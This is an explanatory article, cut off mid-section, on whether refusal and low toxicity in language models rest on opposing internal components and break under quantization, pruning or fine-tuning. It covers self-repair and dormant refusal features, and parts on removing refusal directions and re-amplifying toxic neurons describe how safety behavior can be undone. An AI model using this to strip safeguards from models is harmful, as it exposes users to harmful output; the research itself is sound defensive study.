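# Aligned behavior that rests on opposing internal components, and whether it is brittle

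## What it means for behavior to rest on opposing components

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers then train it further to behave as they want, which is called alignment training. The best-known result is refusal, in which the model declines requests for help with something harmful. Similar training produces political neutrality and a polite tone.

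Most models change after alignment training ends. Quantization stores a model's weights or activations in fewer bits, which rounds them. Pruning deletes weights or neurons to make the model smaller. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another model's outputs. Further fine-tuning trains the model on new data, often for a narrow purpose. Under distribution shift, the model stays the same but receives requests in a form, language or length that alignment training did not cover. The worry with all five changes is that a model may keep its general ability but lose part of its aligned behavior.

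One proposed reason for such a loss is that some parts of the network may push toward refusing while others push toward complying, and the refusal a user sees may be the small difference between two large pushes. A small difference between large quantities is sensitive to slight relative changes in either one. For example, weighing a ship with and without its captain to find the captain's weight would mostly measure the scale's error. Whether language models have the same problem depends on how they combine their parts.

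### A sum of signed contributions

The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, called its embedding, and pass that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose heads bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on one token's vector at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. An attention block's output is itself a sum over its heads, so each head counts as a separate contributor. Here, "component" means anything that adds to the stream, whether a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a feature (a direction in the activations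 that stands for one concept).

What one layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later component writes its opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this. The output weights of these neurons point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so they would erase the direction they detect. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this frees up room in the stream for later layers. Opposition between components may therefore serve only to clear space, with no bearing on any particular behavior.

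After its last layer, the model converts the stream into one score per token, called a logit. To study a choice, researchers usually measure the difference between two logits, such as those for a word that opens a refusal and a word that opens a compliant answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends this measure because it is mostly a linear function of the stream, so each component that writes to the stream adds a definite amount to the difference. Probabilities lack this property, because the same change in the logit difference can change a probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on where it started.

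Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the exact form. They studied how three models of three to four billion parameters pick up a labeling rule from examples in the prompt, and scored each prompt by the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Let e be the embedding, aᵢ the output of head i, mₗ the output of the MLP in layer l, and w the direction that separates the correct label from the wrong one at the model's output. Then

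score = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

where ρ is the root-mean-square size of the final stream, by which the model divides before reading it. Each product with w is the contribution of one component, with its sign. Computed from the separate parts, the right-hand side matched the models' own scores to within 0.05 nats on average. (A nat is a unit of log-probability; a lead of one nat makes one answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other.) In Qwen3-4B, where the average score was +0.68 nats, attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11.

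Component contributions can also be tallied for refusal, using a different measure. Researchers compute a refusal direction by averaging the residual stream over prompts that call for refusal and subtracting its average over harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tests such directions by adding them to the stream, which tends to induce refusal, and by projecting them out, which tends to remove it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) splits the direction into its sources in four open-weight models. For each component, it takes the difference between average output on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, then measures how far that difference points along the refusal direction. Attention blocks made the largest single contributions. The MLPs made smaller contributions across many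 layers, and in Qwen3-4B those of the layer 12 and 14 MLPs pointed against the refusal direction.

So in at least one model, some components work against refusal, but the evidence covers only part of the behavior. The components that Siu and colleagues selected account for 50 to 63% of the refusal direction, and *There Is More to Refusal* finds that refusal involves more than one direction.

This kind of tally also credits whichever component wrote last, even if another supplied the information. In the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, "reader" heads in the upper layers look up the matching label, and later layers turn it into a score. When an example's class changed, the readers' direct writing accounted for about a quarter of the change in the answer. But about sixty percent of the change passed through just twenty of the readers, mostly by way of later components.

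### Net, gross and margin

Write P for the total of all contributions that push toward the behavior, and M for the total size of those that push against it. The net contribution is N = P − M and the gross contribution is G = P + M. The cancellation ratio is

κ = G / |N|

and it equals 1 when every component pushes the same way. It grows without limit as the two sides approach a draw. Numerical analysts have long used the same quantity. El arar, Fasi and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding*, define it as the condition number of a sum, and it multiplies every bound they derive on the relative error of a sum that a computer calculates with rounding.

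A suppressing component works against the behavior that prevails. Researchers usually find out what such a component does through ablation, which means switching it off, or replacing its output with an average, and seeing what changes. Wang (2026) did this in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, using three small Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four labeled examples. One group of heads, the writers, supported the correct label, and another group, the cancellers, worked against it. In the smallest model, on one of two rule families, switching off the writers lowered the score by 0.25 nats, switching off the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and switching off both left it almost unchanged. The two groups cancelled almost completely only in this case. In the other five combinations of model and task, the two separate effects added up to between 1.5 and 4 times the joint effect.

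In the extreme case, the ratio describes only the selected heads, not the whole model, which still produced an answer without those heads. The model also answered only 54.6% of the prompts correctly, not far above chance for a choice between two labels. With the cancellers off, it answered 61.4% correctly.

A cancellation ratio depends on how finely one divides the model. The contributions given above for three bands of layers in Qwen3-4B come to a gross of 0.91 and a net of 0.69, a ratio of only 1.3. Within those same layers, Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads, which they call brakes, that write against whichever label the model saw most recently. Switching off 24 brakes together raised the score by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. The three-band ratio hides most of this opposition because it adds up the contributions within each band first. Two published ratios are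 comparable only if they use the same kind of component and the same score. A head's sign can also change with the task. Wang found that a group of heads that acted as cancellers on one rule task supported correct answers when the task was to give antonyms.

Whether a behavior changes depends on the margin, which is the distance between the score and the point at which the behavior switches. For a difference between two logits, that point is zero, so the margin is the net. For a projection onto a refusal direction, it can lie anywhere. A small margin is therefore easy to confuse with cancellation. A contribution of 10 with a switching point at 9 leaves a margin of 1, and so does a contribution of 10 opposed by one of −9 with a switching point at zero. The only difference is that changing the weights can change the opposing contribution but not a fixed switching point.

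Margins also vary from prompt to prompt, so an average can be misleading. In one of Wang's settings, switching off both groups of heads lowered the mean score by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, because small gains made some wrong answers correct while larger losses on other prompts changed no answers. For refusal, the corresponding measure is the flip rate, which is the share of a model's original refusals that become compliance after a change to the model.

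### What three disturbances do to the net

Suppose that some change to the model multiplies every contribution by its own factor, a little above or below one. Let a be the average relative change on the positive side, weighted by the size of the contributions, and b the same average on the negative side. The net then changes by Pa − Mb. Since P = (G + N)/2 and M = (G − N)/2, the relative change for a positive net is

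ΔN / N = (a + b)/2 + κ(a − b)/2

The first term is the average of the changes to the two sides. The cancellation ratio appears only in the second term, where it multiplies the difference between those changes, so strong opposition amplifies only the effect of changing the two sides unequally.

If everything shrinks or grows by the same proportion, a equals b and the second term disappears. The net changes by that proportion too and keeps its sign, however large κ is. In a real transformer the effect can be smaller still. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution in video models, points out that the output layer receives the stream after normalization, so a logit depends on the stream's direction and not on its length. If the whole stream shrinks evenly, including the embedding, the logit does not change.

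If the errors are independent, however, a and b differ by chance. When each contribution cᵢ has an independent relative error with standard deviation σ, the net typically changes by about σ√(Σcᵢ²). For n contributions of equal size, this is σG/√n, or σκ/√n as a fraction of the net. The same number of unopposed contributions would give σ/√n. Opposition therefore makes the relative error κ times as large, but spreading the behavior over more components reduces it. A behavior with a ratio of 19, spread evenly over 361 components, has the same typical relative error as a behavior that rests on one unopposed component.

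El arar and colleagues also distinguish random from systematic errors. In a long sum, each addition introduces a new rounding error, so errors accumulate rather than average out. But when the errors are random and unbiased, their probabilistic bounds grow only with the square root of the number of terms, while the part due to bias grows with the number of terms.

Now let a change weaken the positive side by a fraction δ and leave the negative side alone. The net falls by δP and reaches zero when

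δ = N/P = 2/(κ + 1)

This formula does not depend on the number of components. The supporting side must lose half its strength before the behavior disappears when the ratio is 3, but only 2% when the ratio is 99.

Behavior with the same ratio of gross to net contributions can rest on very different sets of components. For example, if the positive contributions total 10 and the negative ones total −9, the net is 1, the gross is 19, and the ratio of gross to net is 19. These totals could come from 100 components of nearly equal size or from only two, worth 10 and −9.

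| Disturbance | Net with 100 components | Net with two components |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Every contribution 10% weaker | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Independent errors of 5% | 1, give or take 0.1 | 1, give or take 0.67 |
| Positive side 10% weaker | 0 | 0 |
| Negative side 10% weaker | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If errors follow a bell curve, the net of two components would change sign about 7% of the time. With 100 components, it would almost never change sign, although the cancellation ratio is the same. A single contribution of 10 with a fixed switching point at 9 has the same margin as the two-component case, and it would move by 0.5. Most of the movement in the two-component case would therefore occur even without an opposing component.

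This arithmetic treats each component's contribution as a fixed number that a disturbance then changes. But components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, and some change their own output when another is missing, which researchers call self-repair. The importance of these interactions varies. In Wang's experiments, the effect of switching off both groups was always within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects, so the sum was a reasonable approximation there.

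The five changes can be tentatively matched to the three disturbances. Quantization looks most like independent errors, since the rounding of a weight does not depend on which side that weight serves. Pruning could be lopsided if its rule happens to delete more weights from one side. Fine-tuning on data that favors compliance is lopsided almost by design. Distillation trains the new model on outputs, which reflect the net, so the new model may arrive at the same behavior with a quite different gross. An unfamiliar input may activate only one side. These expectations come from the algebra, and each could be wrong for a given model.

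Opposing components make a behavior fragile only if the behavior depends on just a few components, or if a disturbance affects one side more than the other.

### An older argument about balance

The idea that a system should not depend on a balance between its parts predates these measurements. In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Garrabrant asked that proposals for safe AI be robust to "relative scale", meaning that a system should not need its subsystems to be similarly powerful. In Garrabrant's example, one part of a system suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. The AI company Conjecture later restated the condition in *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) as not relying on symmetrical capabilities between subsystems.

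If the components favoring refusal contribute 10 and those opposing it contribute 9, the refusal would fail this condition in a numerical sense, since weakening the favoring side by a tenth would end it. Garrabrant's example also depends on a balance, but his suggester searches for flaws in its partner, whereas an attention head that happens to write against refusal does not.

In a comment on the post, adamShimi doubted that relative scale was as fundamental as Garrabrant's other two conditions, which concern a whole system becoming more or less capable. The commenter saw no general reason to expect subcomponents to differ much in power, especially when the same method trains both, as in adversarial training, but still found the question interesting and allowed that some proposals might depend on it.

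The objection partly holds for transformers. Training adjusts all of a model's components against one objective, so if a suppressing component grew too strong and refusals began to fail, the next updates would tend to restore them. But this correction stops when that training ends. Quantization and pruning usually come afterward, and further fine-tuning replaces the old objective with a new one. Any of these changes may leave the components mismatched.

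### How widely models spread the load

The behavior that Gao and Gao mapped is an extreme case of work shared among many heads. No head in Qwen3-4B wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so an answer worth 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Fourteen heads carried half of the swing between one answer and the other, and 46 carried 80%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the brakes had almost no effect individually. Of the 288 heads in the layers searched, 271 moved the score by no more than 0.03 nats when switched off alone, yet switching off the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90. Independent errors would largely average out across so many heads, but the effect of a change that weakened the brakes or the readers as a group would not.

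Components that share work are not interchangeable. When Gao and Gao switched off seventeen of the twenty readers, the score fell by 0.89 nats, and making the other three four times as strong recovered only about half of that drop. Counting components therefore overestimates how many a model can lose before its behavior suffers.

Refusal seems to rest on fewer parts. Siu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components where removing the refusal direction works as well as removing it everywhere upstream. Removing it from ten to thirteen attention and MLP blocks, 28 to 48% of those available, kept 88 to 101% of the effect. Removing it from only the remaining blocks did almost nothing in two of the models and had a weak effect in the other two, which suggests that refusal is spread somewhat more widely in those two.

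Individual heads show a similar pattern. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that most heads contribute almost nothing to the refusal directions it examined, while a small subset contributes strongly. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a small fraction of heads that push against refusal. Errors average out less well across a dozen blocks than across a hundred. But each block contains thousands of weights, and rounding changes each one separately, so there may be far more independent errors than blocks.

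Opposition is also common enough that finding some proves little. For example, neighboring layers tend to write partly against each other. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) traces this to the gates on MLP neurons, whereas Patrawala and colleagues (2025) had interpreted it as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. In most current models each MLP neuron has a gate, and the usual gate functions dip slightly below zero when the gate is closed. A closed neuron therefore still passes on a small negative multiple of its input, and for many neurons this subtracts a little of whatever direction they read.

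Across ten such models, the next MLP wrote against an average direction by 15 to 46% of its size, and this opposition was not specific to what the previous layer had written. Continuing the training of Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the dip raised the average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' outputs from −0.184 to +0.021. The same training with the dip left in place ended at −0.170. A high gross contribution may therefore reflect the design of the neurons, so a claim that refusal rests on unusual opposition needs a comparison with behavior unrelated to refusal.

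A result from a different setting gives another reason for caution. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) examines methods that estimate how much each training example influenced a model. Earlier work had used a ratio much like κ, computed on training gradients, to decide which layers to trust. Vitel and Chhabra found that high cancellation in a layer did not reliably predict poor performance. Gradients are not contributions to a refusal score, so the finding does not transfer directly, but it shows that a plausible argument from cancellation can fail when tested.

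### Other reasons a behavior might break

Four other explanations can produce the same symptom, a model that refuses less after a change:

- A weak signal: the activity that carries the behavior is small compared with the rounding noise around it, even if nothing opposes it.
- A thin margin: the score sits close to the switching point, so a modest push in the wrong direction is enough.
- Concentration in few parts: a handful of heads, neurons or weights carry the behavior, and the change happens to damage them.
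- Small training edits: alignment or unlearning moved the weights so little that rounding returns many of them to their old values.

These explanations can overlap, and researchers cannot tell them apart from a flip rate alone. If the behavior rests on opposing components, weakening only the suppressing ones should strengthen it, which the other explanations do not predict. To attribute a failure to opposition, researchers would need to measure both positive and negative contributions to the behavior, show by ablation that the behavior depends on them, and show that the change to the model upset the balance between them. A drop in refusals after quantization does not establish any of these three things.

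## Self-repair after attention heads are removed

The best-studied case of opposing components comes from indirect object identification, a task unrelated to alignment. Researchers give GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, sentences such as "After John and Mary arrived, Mary handed the keys to" and check whether it continues with "John". They score the task by the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Some attention heads copy the right name to the output, while others lower its logit. When the copying heads fail, the opposing heads mostly stop lowering the logit, which makes the answer less fragile than it would be if they continued.

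### Heads that copy a name and heads that push it down

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes three "name mover" heads that do most of the copying. They attend to "John" earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. A few later "negative heads" lower it, but not enough to change the answer.

McDougall and colleagues studied one of these heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7), on ordinary web text to find out why a model would contain them. It mainly prevents careless repetition. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components favor a second "love". L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression, and it accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. So the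 opposition is useful to the model, even though it lowers the score on the name task.

Copy suppression also explains what happens when researchers ablate the name movers:

1. In the intact model, the name movers write "John" into the residual stream.
2. The negative heads use the stream to determine where to attend, so the prediction of "John" draws their attention to that name.
3. Having attended to "John", they write against it.
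4. Without the name movers, the stream no longer predicts "John" strongly, so the negative heads attend to both names about equally and stop favoring the wrong one.

McDougall and colleagues checked the last step by replacing only what the negative heads receive from the name movers. The extra attention to the correct name fell to 0.08 for L10H7 and to 0.0006 for L11H10, the other main negative head.

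They then measured how much of the recovery this accounts for. For every head after the name movers, they subtracted its contribution before the ablation from its contribution afterward and divided by the total change. The negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together supplied 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from "backup heads", which contribute little in the intact model but start copying the right name when the name movers are removed. A name mover's output draws the negative heads' attention toward the name and keeps the backup heads' attention away from it.

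Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three name movers changes the score by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in any measurement of single components in the intact model. To find the backups, they compared each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers. This identified the backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. A cancellation ratio is also measured in the intact model, so it gives no information about dormant backups.

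### How relaxation changes the arithmetic

Suppose a disturbance takes an amount D from the supporting side, and the opposing side relaxes by a fraction r of that loss. The net then falls by

D − rD = (1 − r)D

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example that fits this formula. One component adds x to a logit, and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7x (so r is 0.7), leaving 0.3x. Ablating the first component also removes the second's effect, so the logit falls by 0.3x rather than x. If the second component had still subtracted 0.7x, the total would have been −0.7x, and a behavior that depended on its sign would have flipped.

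The formula for lopsided damage in the previous section assumed an opposing side that stays fixed. With relaxation, the share of support that a model must lose before the net reaches zero becomes

δ = 2 / ((1 − r)(κ + 1))

where κ is the cancellation ratio, as before. In the earlier example of 10 against −9, it takes a loss of a third if r is 0.7, compared with a tenth if the opposition is fixed. If the opposing side always equals nine tenths of the supporting side, r is 0.9, and the net keeps its sign until the support is gone entirely. Opposition of this kind buffers damage, so a high cancellation ratio does not by itself make a behavior fragile.

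However, a suppressing component can buffer only against changes that happen earlier in the network. An error in its own output passes on in full unless a later component responds to it. In the same example with independent errors of 5%, an opposing component that tracks the supporting one lowers the chance that the net changes sign from about 7% to a little over 1%, and all of the remaining risk comes from the opposing component's own errors. Strengthening that component by a ninth would still reduce the net to zero, whatever the value of r.

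GPT-2 Small has some protection of this second kind. When L10H7 suppresses a word, it leaves less for L11H10 to suppress, so ablating L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more. But L11H10 is in the last attention layer, so no later head can compensate in this way if L11H10 is ablated.

### Compensation between whole layers

The name task is narrow and GPT-2 Small is tiny. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit moves when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recompute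 every later layer.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers that rely on the ablated one. To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every other layer. In the examples they show, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed. For instance, when they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 partly compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

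The late MLP layers behaved more like the negative heads. In the intact model they suppressed the most likely token, and they suppressed it less when an attention layer that favored it was removed. Later attention layers compensated more when the ablated layer was early. By the time the ablated layer was layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs suppressing the token less.

The two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. That is an r of about 0.7 in the formula above, although part of this recovery comes from new support rather than from weaker opposition.

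The team that first mapped the name task suspected that dropout causes backup behavior. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so a model would do better if it had spare components. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for backup behavior. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would create a similar pressure to develop spares, but they did not test the idea.

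### Single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are a crude unit, and factual prompts are a small part of what a model reads. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on one million tokens of the text used to train it. They defined

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads showed some self-repair, and so did heads in other model families and sizes.

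The repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, which improved the prediction. Even if r averages 0.7, some prompts may therefore have no protection. This matters for a flip rate, which counts individual failures.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the normalization before the logits. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. They roughly estimate that this restored about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. However, it doesn't protect a behavior that depends on which of two logits is larger, because scaling both by the same amount doesn't change their order.

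Another part of the self-repair came from neurons in the last MLP layer that had been suppressing the correct token. When a head was removed, they suppressed the token less, as the late MLPs in Chinchilla did. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that contributed most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The contributing neurons varied with the prompt. In a smaller Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

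Rushing and Nanda also warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no real input would produce. Some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of those states and have little bearing on how the model normally works.

### A response in proportion to the damage

A recent experiment suggests that compensation starts well before a component fails completely. Otherwise it would be of little use against compression, which slightly alters many components at once. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that strongly influenced the answer. Giving these neurons the values they would have had on the opposite statement cut the score by 53 to 57%.

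They then changed the signal of these core neurons gradually. Let λ be its strength, with 1 for the normal value, 0 for a neutral value and −1 for the value on the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component closely followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core signal is neutral, and γ is the slope of its response to that signal. If a component worked like an emergency switch, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution rose as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed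 the same linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

On this account, self-repair is mostly the release of a response already active in the intact model. A linear relationship also means that losing 5% of the signal produces 5% of the relaxation that losing all of it would, so the value of r should hold for small disturbances too. The evidence comes from a single one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may be quite different elsewhere.

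A negative slope does not show that a unit opposes the verdict in normal use, because a backup that contributes nothing at λ = 1 and gradually takes over would also have one. Some of the units did oppose the verdict at full strength, including one neuron in each model that Ahmad and colleagues examined in detail.

Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than one might expect from Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two numbers are compatible because removing a whole head's output shortens the residual stream, while replacing one neuron value with another does not necessarily do so.

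The opposition between neighboring layers can also weaken when the earlier layer's output shrinks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found such opposition in five of seven model families. When they scaled the earlier layer's output between zero and twice its normal size, the strength of the opposition changed almost in proportion. The closed gates discussed in the previous section could produce this response without a dedicated mechanism. GPT-2 did not show this opposition between layers, so its negative heads must be a separate phenomenon.

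Some opposition cannot relax, however. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines the negative contributions to tokens that a model considered and rejected. The ratio of negative to positive contributions was about the same for these tokens as for a token picked at random. About half of the negative contributions in GPT-2, and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen, came from a constant that each component writes regardless of the text. A constant has an r of zero, so estimating r requires an intervention; the signs of the contributions in an intact model are not enough.

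### From one removal to many

These ablation experiments left the rest of the model's weights unchanged. Compression changes the supporting heads, the negative heads and the backups all at once, so it also damages the components that would compensate. For the name task, researchers have measured the opposition between heads and shown by ablation that the score depends on it, but they did not test whether quantizing or pruning the model upsets the balance. Whether later layers also counteract rounding errors is a separate question, which comes up again with weight quantization.

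Adding up the effects of single removals is a poor way to predict the effect of a joint removal. In the name task, removing the name movers and their backups together did more damage than the separate effects would suggest. *Accordion* (2026) reports eight tests on a model that runs some of its layers twice. Researchers removed the second pass of three layers, first one at a time and then together. In four tests the joint damage was smaller, at most a third of the sum of the separate effects, and in the other four the two were nearly equal. The experiment does not show whether compensation was the cause.

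Some abilities may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four models distinguish living things from objects. After removing the whole circuit that supported this distinction, the researchers searched the rest of each model in the same way and found almost nothing that could replace the circuit. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components. Rushing and Nanda likewise had the impression that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not benefit from self-repair.

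The value of r can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that when a model was fine-tuned on the name task itself, the self-repair of one name mover grew steadily before shifting abruptly. The paper suggests this happened because fine-tuning had added backup heads, but the experiment was preliminary. Fine-tuning for another purpose could just as well weaken the backups that an aligned behavior relies on.

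### Recovery from damaged inputs

Damage can also come from the prompt. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions to five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, and in other tests inserted irrelevant sentences. They also trained small attention-only transformers only on intact number sequences, then tested them on corrupted ones. All of the models sometimes still gave the right answer, but accuracy fell as the corruption increased.

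To find where the recovery happens, Garg and Beck restored the clean activations at one position at a time and measured how much this helped. In the first layer of the larger of the small models, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an intact position had the larger effect. Switching off some or all of the eight heads in one layer left average accuracy close to normal, so no single set of heads seemed to be responsible.

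Failed recoveries are more informative about fragility. Garg and Beck compared the actual change in the output with a linear prediction from the size of the internal disturbance. For small steps away from the clean state, the prediction was accurate whether or not the model eventually recovered. Over the full distance, its error was about eight times as large when recovery failed as when it succeeded. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response of later components levels off when the core signal goes beyond full reversal. Both results suggest that one should not extrapolate an r from small disturbances to large ones.

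Garg and Beck describe this recovery as related to but distinct from self-repair after ablation, and they did not measure opposing contributions. In their tasks, the corruption did not change the correct answers, but heads that suppress refusal may respond differently to an unfamiliar harmful request.

### Dormant refusal features

The most direct evidence on self-repair in an aligned behavior comes from Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features that mattered for refusing a harmful prompt were inactive when the model read that prompt normally, as were 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma. They concluded that these features stay dormant until other refusal features are suppressed, and then partly take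 over. In Llama, 74% of the redundant features they examined became active when other refusal features were suppressed.

When these features were turned up during harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful at moderate levels and refused to discuss it at higher levels. Llama only produced an occasional stray "no". So at least in Gemma, the dormant features seem to carry something like a tendency to refuse.

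These features resemble the backup heads of the name task more than the negative heads, because they add support when it is missing. They suggest that refusal has more backup than a count of active components would show, which is further evidence against the simple fragility claim. But Prakash and colleagues did not measure how much of a refusal score the dormant features restore, so there is no value of r for refusal. The features also vary with the training run of the autoencoder used to find them. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

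It is also unclear whether dormant features would survive compression. Pruning methods often rank parts of a model by how active they are on sample text. Such a method could delete dormant refusal features first, and the model's refusals would not change until the main features were also damaged.

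## Toxicity reduction by preference training in four models

Toxic language is easier to study than refusal, because a classifier can score it on a continuous scale and even small models produce plenty of it. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, traced the effect of direct preference optimization (DPO) through the MLP neurons of GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that training moved slightly more than half of the neurons away from toxicity and the rest toward it. They suggested that small disruptions anywhere in a model trained this way could bring toxicity back, but they did not test this.

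### The training method

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the probability of the answer under the model in training and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy of the original. A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, training minimizes

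loss = −log σ(β[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the difference counts. At the start of training, both values of r are zero, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. With a β of 0.1, which Yang and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.626.

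The loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, so any set of weight changes that widens the gap between those probabilities will lower it, even if some changes work against others. Yang and colleagues also penalized departures from the original model, which keeps individual changes small.

### An explanation based on a few toxic neurons

The first detailed account of how DPO reduces toxicity came from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using GPT-2 Medium's final residual stream. The probe's weights form a vector W that gives a direction for toxicity. They then compared this direction with what each MLP neuron writes. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

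MLP output = Σ mᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is a fixed vector, called the neuron's value vector, and mᵢ is the neuron's activation on the current text. The value vectors closest to W mostly promote curse words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the residual stream lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text.

Lee and colleagues then applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, although the weights barely changed. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons had become less active. Many small changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream out of the region that activates them. Much of this movement came from almost inactive neurons. Their activations were slightly negative, like those of the closed gates described earlier, so changing a value vector in one direction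 moved the stream in the opposite direction.

To show that the toxic ability remained, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. But the change was large and targeted, so it reveals little about the effect of ordinary disturbances. It also does not show that DPO worked by suppressing those neurons, because making them ten times as sensitive could outweigh a reduction in toxicity that came from elsewhere in the model.

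### Patching the toxic neurons

Yang and colleagues, including Lee, tested this account with activation patching, which copies activations from one model or run into another. They averaged each neuron's activation after DPO over the same 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt, then ran the original model with selected neurons held at those averages. If DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, patching only those neurons should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

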